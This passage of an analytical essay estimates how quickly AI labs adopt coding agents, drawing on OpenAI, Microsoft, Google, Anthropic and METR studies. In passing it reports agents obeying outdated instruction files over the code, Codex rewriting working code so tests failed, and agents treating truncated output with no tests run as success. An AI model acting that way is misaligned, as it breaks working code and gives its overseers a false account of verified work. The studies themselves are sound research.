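Lab leaders' predicted dates also have a track record, though a short one. In March 2025, according to The Information, Amodei expected AI to take over 90% of *all* coding within three to six months. On the logistic curve above, Claude was writing only about 23% of Anthropic's own merged code six months later, and it passed 90% almost a year after the end of his range. His forecast was closer on the looser count that includes scripts. Still, at the company he knew best, he was roughly right about the direction but much too early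 on the date, so a forecaster should probably add some time to OpenAI's date of March 2028.

### Other classes to choose from

A forecaster who rejects developer tools as a reference class could instead use the public's uptake of ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares it with household technologies such as electricity, which took about four decades to reach 70% of American homes. Later technologies spread faster, and extending that trend to 2022 suggests ChatGPT would have needed about eight years to reach 10% of the population and ten and a half to reach 30%. Weekly use reached 10% of Americans in just under two years and 30% about six months later.

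A forecaster who applied the household trend to ChatGPT would have been wrong by a factor of four, which is a good warning against relying on old averages. But ChatGPT's adoption is weak evidence about adoption in a lab. People could try ChatGPT by opening a website, and nobody had to approve their use of it or rearrange a team around it. Most used it lightly, and only about 5% had a paid subscription in April 2025. Epoch AI itself calls it debatable whether household technologies are the most informative reference class for ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's users differ from a lab's research staff at least as much as ChatGPT differs from household technologies.

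Hiring is closer than a tool rollout to how the labs describe what they are doing. Anthropic compares Claude's progress with an employee's. A new employee fixes a broken button that someone else has found. A more experienced one is given a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and works out how to reach it. The most senior employees decide what to build next. Few employees improve as quickly as Claude has. In six months, its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points to 76%, as judged by another copy of Claude.

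This class is appealing because companies already know how to absorb new people. They give newcomers limited permissions, check their work and widen the permissions as trust grows. Clark likewise describes delegation as depending on a manager's confidence in someone's skills and in their ability to work alone while keeping to what the manager intended. A lab can use many of these practices for agents instead of inventing a new procedure, as Google had to for static analysis.

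No company has taken on 30,000 junior staff in a few months with only a few thousand people to supervise them. When a company hires at a normal rate, some of the new staff become managers. Agents that share a model may also share its faults, so thousands may make the same mistake, whereas one bad hire usually affects one team. Hiring is useful for thinking about where delays might arise, but there is no published set of times from which to calculate an average.

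Developers can move from one AI model to the next within a couple of months. Epoch AI looked at usage on OpenRouter, a service through which developers use models from many companies. For Anthropic's models, nearly all paid use moved to the newest one within two months, largely because developers could plug it into the systems they already had. Google's models were a partial exception. Gemini 2.0 Flash remained the most used Gemini model even after several versions of Gemini 2.5 came out, although its share of Gemini use fell from 100% to less than half in about a month. Phone updates follow a similar pattern. Half of eligible iPhones moved from iOS 17 to iOS 18 in about five weeks, but it took around five months to reach 70%.

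When a lab already uses agents, this class is probably the best fit for the uptake of a new one, because the lab has already dealt with most of the causes of delay in the old rollouts. Engineers have learned to instruct an agent, the security team has decided what it may access, and the code-review system accepts its changes. All of this is in place for a new model on its first day. Engineers still have to learn whether to trust the new model, but they can find out by giving it the tasks they gave the last one. Slow adopters also matter less, because a lab can make the new model the default or switch off the old one.

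The invented lab with the two forecasters is in this position, since its new agent replaces an earlier one. The relevant average for predicting when its engineers will use the new agent is closer to two months than three years, and even the colleague's forecast of six months looks cautious.

That average doesn't help estimate absorption. Developers on OpenRouter can switch models without changing how they work, and a lab can do the same and gain very little. Anthropic went through three generations of Claude by the end of 2024 while code merged per engineer stayed flat. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself and engineers no longer had to copy its suggestions into their own files. If the next model is good enough to change how researchers divide their work, the lab faces something closer to a new rollout, and the older tools become a more relevant reference class again.

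### The claims that need testing

Model switching also can't explain why the first agents spread so quickly, because there was no earlier agent to replace. Opponents of the precedent attribute that speed to three differences between the labs and the companies in the older cases. Each of these explanations is a testable claim about what causes a tool to spread.

1. Building a tool makes a company adopt it faster. Staff get new versions before anyone else, and they work alongside the people who can fix whatever annoys them. If this is right, tools that companies built for themselves should have spread faster than tools they bought, and a lab's staff should be well ahead of outside customers who have the same agent.

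2. Agents can fit themselves to existing code, so a lab avoids the years that Google spent on individual fixes and Microsoft spent preparing Git for Windows. In that case, agents should work well in large, old codebases that nobody has tidied up for them, and companies shouldn't have to rearrange much before they benefit.

3. Competition to automate AI research makes leaders remove obstacles that they would otherwise tolerate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a business plan built on "closing the loop", in which AI improves its successors, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. If such pressure speeds up adoption, companies with close rivals should have taken up comparable tools sooner than companies without them.

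## Does building the tool speed its adoption?

The older rollouts give little sign that companies adopt a tool faster because they built it. But OpenAI's staff are far ahead of customers who have the same agent. Much of their lead seems to come from things any employer could copy, such as unlimited use and training sessions.

### What a lab gains by making its own assistant

A company that wants to buy a coding agent has to wait for its release, compare vendors, agree on a price and convince its lawyers and security staff that it can trust the vendor with its code. A lab that makes its own agent skips most of this. According to Toner and colleagues, researchers often start using a new model before the public can. The lab's security staff still have to decide which systems the agent may touch, because an agent can do damage no matter who made it.

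A lab also avoids paying the list price for its own tool. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a study of Microsoft's engineers, cites a report that Meta's heaviest AI user got through about 281 billion tokens in 30 days. (Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.) At $5 per million tokens, that would cost more than $1.4 million. A lab pays only for the chips, so nobody has to approve an invoice, though it could otherwise use those chips for experiments or paying customers.

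Toner and colleagues describe a "dual advantage" for researchers at frontier labs. These researchers know the models' strengths and weaknesses well enough to choose suitable tasks for them. The models' developers also know AI research better than any other work, so they tend to build and test models in ways that make them useful for it.

One researcher at the Georgetown workshop said models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours, at least on well-chosen tasks. Someone who has watched a model's development is probably better at choosing such tasks. Another participant had used his company's internal tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. He couldn't have made nearly as many himself, and the company could use the environments to train later models.

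Engineers at a lab can also complain directly to the people who make the agent. But engineers at Google could do the same with the static-analysis team, which reworded a warning because colleagues kept reporting it as broken.

### The older tools were in-house too

Google built its automated coverage system, and Meta built CodeCompose. Google's engineers had early access to the coverage system, worked at the same company as its developers and had no vendor to deal with, yet it took three to seven years for most of them to use it. Windows engineers moved to Git, an outside tool, in a weekend, but only after Microsoft had spent close to a year making it work at that scale. If the slow rollouts also had the advantages of building the tool, those advantages can't be enough to make a new rollout fast.

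Building a tool in-house might still speed its adoption. Five rollouts are too few to isolate that effect, especially when some companies switched the tool on for everyone and others waited for people to choose it. The older cases suggest only that any such effect was too small to overcome opt-in adoption and awkward old code.

Coding agents may differ from earlier developer tools because they are among a frontier lab's main products. When Google's engineers ignored FindBugs, the company missed some bug fixes, but its advertising business carried on. If a lab's engineers find its agent irritating, customers probably do too, so the lab has a commercial reason to fix the problem quickly. A Google spokesperson quoted by Business Today (2026) said that internal use of the company's coding tools was "turbocharging our model and AI tooling development". Google has an incentive to say so, but the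 mechanism is plausible.

The other difference is that a lab can train the agent on the work it assists. If the agent keeps failing at a job, the lab can use that job to train the next version. Google's coverage system didn't get better at handling a project's awkward tests by failing on them.

But customers soon get that version too. Training on the lab's own tasks gives its staff a lasting edge only where their work differs from customers' work. Much ordinary programming is similar everywhere, so the edge should be largest in research.

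### Codex inside and outside OpenAI

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether a lab's staff are ahead of its customers. It covers the use of OpenAI's agent, Codex, by people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an outside organisation, and OpenAI's own workers. All the authors have ties to OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors.

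The share of users in the table is the fraction of Codex or ChatGPT users who used Codex in the previous 28 days. The share of output tokens is the fraction of the two products' total output that Codex generated. The last two rows cover Codex users during one week in June 2026. A skill is a reusable set of instructions for a task, which colleagues can share.

| Measure | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
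|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Ran more than one agent at once | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |
| Used at least one skill | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

These figures leave out rival products. An outside engineer who asks ChatGPT questions but writes code with Claude Code looks like someone who hasn't taken up agents, so the table probably exaggerates OpenAI's lead. Many of the individuals also have no code to write. But the gap is still wide when only engineers are compared. The average engineer at an outside organisation generated 26.8% of their tokens with Codex, against 99% for the average engineer at OpenAI.

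OpenAI's staff took months to switch to Codex after the company built it. The tool first came out in April 2025, in a limited form. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that through August the average employee generated less than 10% of their tokens with it. The average engineer passed 50% by December and 90% by March 2026. Legal and recruiting staff used it for almost none of their tokens in January and about 20% in early April, but then reached 75% within a month.

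The logistic curve used earlier for Claude's share of Anthropic's code gives a rough estimate of how long these departments would take to go from 10% to 90%. The engineers went from half to 90% in about three months, which implies around six months for the full range. The legal and recruiting staff went from 20% to 75% in one month, which implies less than two. Both times are much shorter than the 13.6 months for Claude, but they measure something easier to change. A lawyer who uses AI once a week and switches from ChatGPT to Codex goes from 0% to 100% while doing almost all their work as before.

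OpenAI's lawyers are a useful test of the builder argument because they didn't build Codex and it wasn't designed for their work. The average lawyer there generates more than 85% of their tokens with Codex, compared with 1.9% for the average legal user at an outside organisation. OpenAI's lawyers presumably know little more than other lawyers about how the model works, but they can use it as much as they like, their managers want them to, and their colleagues share advice. They also switched rapidly during a company-wide push that included training sessions and regular requests for feedback.

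A law firm with enough money could do most of this. Working near the developers probably helped OpenAI's lawyers too, but the study can't separate that effect from the other influences. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, people would use it similarly wherever they had access to it. They call OpenAI an "unusually favorable environment" and warn against treating it as typical. That matters less when forecasting adoption at frontier labs, which mostly share those favourable conditions.

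In the study, OpenAI's patterns of use in the second half of 2025 looked much like those of outside organisations in June 2026, which puts its staff roughly six months to a year ahead. If customers follow the same path, building the tool and all the other advantages of working at OpenAI together brought uptake forward by that much. This lead is substantial when models improve every few months, but it is much smaller than the difference between a few months and the years that Google's coverage system took.

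In OpenAI's research department, the median number of output tokens per active user, counting both Codex and ChatGPT, rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, or about one doubling every 38 days. It rose 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal.

Agent use rose most in research, as we would expect if OpenAI's agents suited its own research especially well. But the engineers had started moving to Codex earlier, so their use may have had less room to grow. OpenAI set each department's starting level to 1 and didn't publish the underlying amounts, so we can't tell whether researchers now use agents more than engineers do or only started from a lower level.

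A 56-fold rise in tokens also doesn't mean a 56-fold rise in research. An agent that opens files, runs tests and tries again produces far more text than a chatbot answering a question, so switching to agents raises the total by itself. An agent that fails four times before it succeeds generates more tokens than one that succeeds on the first try. The study doesn't measure whether the work was good, how long people spent checking it or whether projects finished sooner. OpenAI addressed research speed separately in a September 2026 report.

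There is better evidence that some employees reorganised their own work. In one week of June, 28.6% of OpenAI's Codex users ran five or more agents at once at some point, which requires them to divide up work, track it and review the results. But the change was very uneven. On June 11, the median employee's agents ran for a combined 2.5 hours, while employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent time a day.

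### Microsoft's two agents

In early 2026, Microsoft offered its engineers two coding agents, one made by its subsidiary GitHub (Copilot CLI) and one bought from Anthropic (Claude Code). Both work from the command line, where programmers type instructions as text. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, followed tens of thousands of its engineers from January 5 to April 29.

They studied adoption only for Copilot CLI, and only among software engineers who hadn't used it before January 5. They excluded engineers with access to Claude Code, who faced a different choice. For each remaining engineer, they modelled the chance of a first try in each week:

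*log-odds of a first try = week + division + the engineer's background + colleagues' recent use*

The week term accounts for anything that affected everyone at once, such as a holiday, and the division term accounts for differences between parts of the company. Background includes seniority, years at Microsoft, earlier pull requests and past use of Copilot in a code editor. Colleagues' use covers the previous 14 days, so it can change from week to week. An engineer leaves the data after trying the tool.

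A similar model estimated who kept using it, which the researchers defined as using it on at least 5 of the first 14 days.

| Engineer's situation | Compared with | Odds of trying it | Odds of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25% of skip-level peers used it | None did | +216% | +66% |
| Direct manager used it | Manager didn't | +82% | +22% |
| Used Copilot in an editor on 60 or more days | Never did | +83% | 12–15% lower |
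| Created 2 or more pull requests a week | Created none | +34% | +31% |

Skip-level peers are people who report up to the same manager's manager. A 216% increase in the odds makes them 3.16 times as high, but the probability rises by less. If an engineer without such peers had a 5% chance of trying the tool in a given week, the higher odds would raise it to about 14%.

Seniority and years at the company made much less difference. This could mean that engineers copy their colleagues, or that similar people work together and would have tried the tool anyway. A manager who uses the tool may also have told the team to use it.

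Every engineer in this part of the study worked for the company that made the tool, so building it in-house can't explain why some engineers tried it and others didn't. Uptake at a lab may be so fast partly because nearly all of a person's colleagues already use agents. A company that bought its agent would get the same effect once enough of its staff had started using it.

Having made earlier tools can even slow the adoption of a new one. Microsoft engineers had been using Copilot in their editors for years, and those who used it were more likely to try the command-line version but less likely to stay with it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that these engineers had a familiar tool to go back to. OpenAI's staff similarly kept using ChatGPT for months after Codex came out.

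To estimate the effect on output, the researchers compared the output of active engineers who used either agent in the week of January 5 with a forecast of their output without the agents. They based the forecast on those engineers' earlier output and the output of colleagues who never used either agent. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than forecast, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. When the researchers repeated the test with a false start date in October 2025, they found no clear effect, as expected.

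The gain also lasted. It was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, another AI coding tool, the benefit disappeared by the third month. But Microsoft's engineers chose whether to adopt, and the method can't rule out something else that affected only the adopters, such as a product launch.

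Microsoft's 24% gain is closer to the 17.5% that Google measured for Transform Code than to the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer at Anthropic. Microsoft and Anthropic both build agents, so building them can't explain the difference between their results.

Part of the difference between Microsoft's and Anthropic's gains comes from what each company counts. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found that in public projects the median commit (a saved set of changes) added 31 lines when an agent helped and 11 when a person worked alone. Counting pull requests may therefore understate Microsoft's gain, and counting code may overstate Anthropic's.

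Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared the two agents among engineers who had used only one of them. Engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in weeks when they didn't. For Claude Code, the increase was 11.4%. By this measure, the in-house tool appeared more than twice as useful as the outside one, even though public comparisons at the time generally favoured Claude Code.

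That would be good evidence for the builder argument if Microsoft had assigned the tools at random, but it gave Claude Code to particular divisions and individuals, whose work may have differed from other engineers' work. Engineers may also have used the two tools for different jobs. The comparison also treats one day of use in a week the same as five. Across both tools, the increase was 15% in weeks with three days of use and 50% in weeks with five or more, so Copilot CLI could look better only because people used it on more days. The researchers also work for a company that sells Copilot.

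It isn't clear how far Copilot counts as in-house. The researchers disclose that they used GitHub Copilot for their own analysis and drafting, mostly with Anthropic's Claude models, so Microsoft had built the software around the model but not the model itself. The researchers think Microsoft may have fitted that software to the way its engineers work. That would be a real advantage of building the tool, but a customer could get part of it by adapting the software around a bought model.

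A company that builds its own tool can speed up adoption by taking away the alternative. Soon after the study ended, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw Claude Code from most engineers in about a month and told them to move to its own Copilot CLI.

### Google as a counterexample

Microsoft appears to have taken up coding agents early, judging by public code. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, for signs of coding agents, such as instruction files for them. In February 2026, 25.8% of Microsoft's projects had such files, compared with 12.1% of all projects. Microsoft was also the earliest adopter among the large organisations.

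Google makes coding agents too, but only 9.9% of its projects had these files, below the overall rate. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, had one of the highest rates, at 35.4%, though it isn't a leading maker of agents. The measure is crude, because developers can hide the signs of agent use and public projects may differ from a company's private code. Still, the figures give little reason to think that making an agent guarantees early use.

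Accounts from inside Google conflict. Willison (2026) quotes Steve Yegge, a former Google programmer, relaying a friend's description of the company's engineers as 20% heavy users of agents, 20% refusers and 60% users of simpler AI tools. Yegge compared this split with the one at the tractor maker John Deere. Someone replying on Google's behalf said that more than 40,000 of its engineers used agentic coding every week, and someone else replied that Yegge's post was "completely false".

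The numbers may conflict less than the tone suggests. Google's study of Transform Code covered about 54,000 engineers, so 40,000 weekly users would be roughly three-quarters of a group that size. The remaining quarter could include a fifth who refuse, and many of the weekly users may use agents only lightly.

Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) reports that AI wrote about half of Google's code in February 2026. If that figure includes code completion, as Google's earlier ones did, it isn't comparable with the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. In April, Google was forming a "strike team" amid a new push for staff to use its AI coding tools, which suggests that uptake was lower than its leaders wanted.

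Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding*, an excerpt from a Bloomberg report, suggests that building its own tools had slowed Google down. The company had spread Gemini's abilities across half a dozen coding products, and some engineers were struggling to adopt AI coding at all. Some preferred Claude Code, but Google barred most employees from using it or Codex, citing security, though those with a business case could request an exception.

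Google later relaxed its position. *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that by September Google had given more engineers access to Claude Opus 5, with quotas and through its own Antigravity platform. A lab that builds one of the best agents may adopt agents several months sooner, but a lab with a weaker agent may lose that time if it keeps its staff from using a better one.

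## Can agents adapt to existing code, or must people still adapt?

Coding agents remove most of the migration work that delayed older tools, because they can start on code that nobody has prepared for them. But people have to check what the agents produce, and that work continues after the rollout ends.

### One team, two changes

Suppose a company gives a team of engineers a new build system, the software that assembles a program from its source code. The engineers have to rewrite the configuration files that list what each part of their program depends on. The old system worked even when these lists had gaps, but the new one doesn't, so they have to find every missing entry. They also have to learn new commands and run both systems side by side until the results match. They get almost no benefit until they finish.

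Suppose the team gets a coding agent instead, and an engineer asks it to fix a bug that drops the last record of every file. The agent searches for the code that reads files, looks up the command that runs the tests, and writes a fix. One test fails, so it revises the fix and runs the tests again. An engineer reviews the result and merges it that afternoon.

| Cost | New build system | Coding agent |
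|---|---|---|
| Setting it up | Infrastructure staff install it | Infrastructure staff install it, and security staff decide what it may access |
| Fitting it to the code | The team rewrites its configuration once | The agent searches the code for each task, and the company pays for the computing |
| Learning it | All eight engineers learn new commands | Engineers learn which tasks to hand over and how to describe them |
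| Unwritten knowledge | Engineers keep it in their heads | Someone writes it down and keeps it current, or reviewers correct the resulting mistakes |
| Checking the result | The team compares old and new builds once | Reviewers check every change |

Suppose the migration takes 200 hours of the team's time. The agent takes 20 hours to set up, and each of its changes needs 15 minutes more checking than a colleague's would. After *n* changes, the agent has taken up 20 + 0.25*n* hours, which equals the migration's 200 hours when *n* is 720. At 20 changes a week, the team reaches that point in about eight months.

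By then the agent has made 720 changes for the team, whereas the build system is of little use until they have spent nearly all of the 200 hours. A team with a deadline has good reason to postpone the migration but much less reason to postpone trying the agent. The small effort needed to start using the agent helps explain fast uptake, but we can't use it to predict how much time the team will save in the end.

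An agent could also do much of the migration, since a computer can check whether a program builds. In similar work in April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, though Anthropic says nobody would otherwise have done the work, so those years don't count as time saved. Google's coverage team had a comparable job, making hundreds of individual fixes to other teams' projects. That obstacle slowed Google for years but now looks much smaller.

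### METR's two trials

In early 2025, AI tools worked poorly on large, old codebases. The best evidence is a randomised trial by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Its 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

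Each developer listed real tasks, most of them bugs to fix or features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Those who could mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their hours, including any time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour. The result was:

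*change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1*

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), after adjusting for how hard they had expected each task to be. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

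Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it when it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large and complex. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The AI also lacked knowledge that wasn't written down. For example, one developer knew that a line had to stay because of an odd case involving older data, but the model had never been given that data.

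That trial is out of date, since its models are several generations old. METR began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement.

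The second trial was harder to interpret because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has two such tasks and eight others that take two hours each with or without AI. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, it will show no saving. The actual selection was much less extreme, but METR thinks it probably made the measured speed-up too low.

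METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and tries to correct for the missing developers and tasks. It estimates a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions that deliberately favour AI. The developers' reluctance to give up AI is good evidence of uptake but weaker evidence of speed, because developers in the first trial thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down.

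### Writing down what the agent can't see

A team can put some of its unwritten knowledge into an instruction file. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and Codex reads AGENTS.md. These files usually contain build and test commands, an overview of the code, and the team's conventions. If agents were of little use without such a file, writing one would be a new kind of migration work.

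The controlled studies suggest that agents do about as well without an instruction file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised success by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Agents did slightly worse with files they had generated themselves than with no file. Using a file also raised the cost of running the agents by over 20% on average, because they followed its instructions and did more exploring and testing.

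Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result from 17 tasks in three projects. Claude Code passed 53% of its attempts without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex passed 59% without and 57% with. The study was so small that it would often have missed even a 30-point effect. But Khatri also looked at attempts that only just failed, and found engineering mistakes that a better description of the project wouldn't have prevented. In one, the agent's code should have renewed a login token before it expired, but instead it waited for a failure and then retried.

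Instruction files may still save time. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that an agent's median completion time was 29% shorter with a file. One of Khatri's projects shows how this can happen. Its file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code ran the full suite less often when it had the warning.

So a team can start without an instruction file and add one later, which is much easier than migrating to a new build system. But these experiments leave out the work of specifying tasks. Many of the original task descriptions in Gloaguen and colleagues' projects were too vague to test, so an AI model with access to the finished solution rewrote them as detailed specifications. On a real team, an engineer has to supply that detail before anyone has solved the problem.

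Instruction files also go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company projects in which nearly three-quarters of AI configuration files had never changed after they were added. For 24 days, the AGENTS.md file in OpenAI's Codex project contained an instruction for agents to update a document that no longer existed.

Xu and Wu tested what agents do with outdated instructions by building 40 small projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. Agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

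Xu and Wu trace this to training. Models learn to rank instructions above anything they read through a tool, which protects them from malicious text hidden in a web page. Agents therefore treat the instruction file as an instruction and the code as mere reading material. Adding one sentence that told the agents to follow the code when it conflicted with the file raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. This helps only when the code contains the right answer, and unwritten knowledge isn't in the code.

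### Tests and permissions

An agent can correct its own work only if it gets a signal that the work is wrong. That signal usually comes from tests, which vary a lot in quality. *SWE-bench*, a standard benchmark, uses projects' own tests to judge whether an agent has fixed a real bug. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which 29.6% of the fixes that passed behaved differently from the developers' own. In another study it cites, stronger tests rejected about one in five of the top agents' fixes that the original tests had accepted.

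Their own experiment shows that an agent can also get a success signal without running any tests. In one real project, the tests had moved to a new folder, but AGENTS.md still gave the old location. Agents that used the old command ran no tests, but the computer reported success because of how the agents had shortened the output. In 19 of 40 runs with the outdated command, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its fix ran no tests.

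The agents nearly always recovered and fixed the bug, taking about two extra steps per run. None of them corrected the file, so the next agent would hit the same problem. This resembles, on a small scale, what happens when an old tool is used on old code. The agent gets past the obstacle without help, which Google's coverage system couldn't do, but a person still has to notice the obstacle and remove it.

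People therefore still need to prepare for agents by improving their tests. An agent can write tests too, but if it has misunderstood what the code is for, its tests may repeat the mistake. Research code is even harder to test, because an experiment can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing.

Teams also need to set up permissions, since they can't rely on written rules to keep an agent out of places it shouldn't go. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a tool that achieved 88.3% compliance by enforcing rules through outside checks, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

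### Building the code around the agent

The opposite approach is to reorganise the code to suit the agent. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that began with an empty project in August 2025 and let Codex write everything, including the tests and documentation. Five months later the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of internal users. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

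Progress was slower than expected at first, even though the lack of old code should have made this the easiest possible case for an agent. This was because Codex lacked the tools and structure to work towards large goals, and the engineers spent their time supplying them. They gave Codex access to the product's logs and let it operate the product through a web browser, so that it could reproduce a bug and check its own fix.

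The team also tried putting everything Codex needed to know into one large AGENTS.md, but this failed because the file took up context Codex needed for the task and quickly filled with outdated rules. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a structured set of documents, which automatic checks help keep current. The engineers also had to add to the project anything they had agreed in a chat or kept in their heads, because Codex couldn't use it otherwise.

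Codex copied bad patterns as readily as good ones. For a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up. It then wrote its standards into the project and had Codex regularly look for violations and propose fixes, most of which a person could review in under a minute. People's attention was still scarce, so the team let agents do almost all the code review and merged changes with few required checks.

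Lopopolo warns that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without similar investment. So even under ideal conditions, people had to adapt a lot. But a few engineers did so in months while shipping a product, whereas Microsoft spent close to a year on Git before the Windows team could use it at all. The tenfold saving is Lopopolo's team's own estimate, and no second team built the same thing by hand for comparison.

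Tidying old code seems to matter less than this example might suggest. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi, 2026) compared clean and messy versions of the same projects in 660 trials with Claude Code. The agent's success rate was the same on both. On clean code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and went back to files it had already opened 34% less often. Trivedi works for a company that sells code-quality tools, which makes his finding of no effect on success somewhat more credible. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) found that medium-sized models broke healthy code less often than unhealthy code, while Claude Code showed no significant difference. A lab with a strong agent probably doesn't need to clean up its code before using the agent.

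### How labs differ from METR's sample

Some differences between METR's first trial and work at AI labs suggest that labs should gain more. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so its code is younger than the typical project in the trial, and Claude wrote most of the recent code. Much research code serves a single experiment and doesn't need the polish expected in well-known open-source projects. Lab staff also have far more practice with agents, whereas only 44% of the developers in the trial had used Cursor before. However, METR saw no clear improvement over the developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

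Labs share other features with METR's sample. Lab researchers know their own code well, and METR's developers lost the most time on the kinds of task they knew best. Young companies may also pass on more of their knowledge in conversation. A researcher who remembers why last year's version of an experiment failed can save a week of computing, but an agent will repeat the mistake if nobody wrote down the reason.

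In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with its model Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

The first METR trial offers a rough way to adjust the fourfold gain estimated by Anthropic's staff. Developers in the trial thought AI had reduced their time to 0.80 of what it would have been, but AI had actually increased it to 1.19 times, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their actual gain would be about 2.7-fold. The same error may not apply to different people with much better tools, but even the adjusted figure is far from a slowdown.

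Anthropic's data on coding sessions come closer to testing whether agents can handle unprepared work. Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, which have no clear specification and leave the engineer unsure what the answer looks like. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

In one such session, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. Nobody had reorganised anything for Claude. It diagnosed the problem by examining a live system, as an experienced engineer would, which no older developer tool could have done.

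The success rate is an imperfect measure because the copy of Claude that judges the work may miss the same faults as the copy that did it. Staff might also have learned which problems to hand over, which would raise the rate even if the model stayed the same. But a 50-point rise in six months is hard to explain without a large improvement in the agent.

### What users need to know

The people using the agent still make a difference. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude rated each user's expertise in the task based on the transcript. An accountant who had never written Python could be rated an expert if they knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce. A session counted as a verified success if the user got what they wanted and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests.

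Among sessions with similar kinds of work and similar estimated value, novices reached verified success 15% of the time, and users rated intermediate or above did so 28% to 33% of the time. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%.

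This helps a lab that wants to move fast. Retraining in past rollouts taught people how to use the tool, but with agents the useful knowledge is mostly about the problem, and a lab's researchers already have it. Being competent, without being outstanding, is also enough to get most of the benefit. However, the study can't prove that expertise causes success, because Claude rated both from the same transcript and may have rated people as more expert because their sessions succeeded.

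The study is compatible with METR's finding that developers lost more time on familiar tasks, because the study measures success with an agent rather than time saved. An expert can be more likely than a novice to get a good result from an agent and still save less time, because the expert would have been quick without it.

### Reliability and the cost of checking

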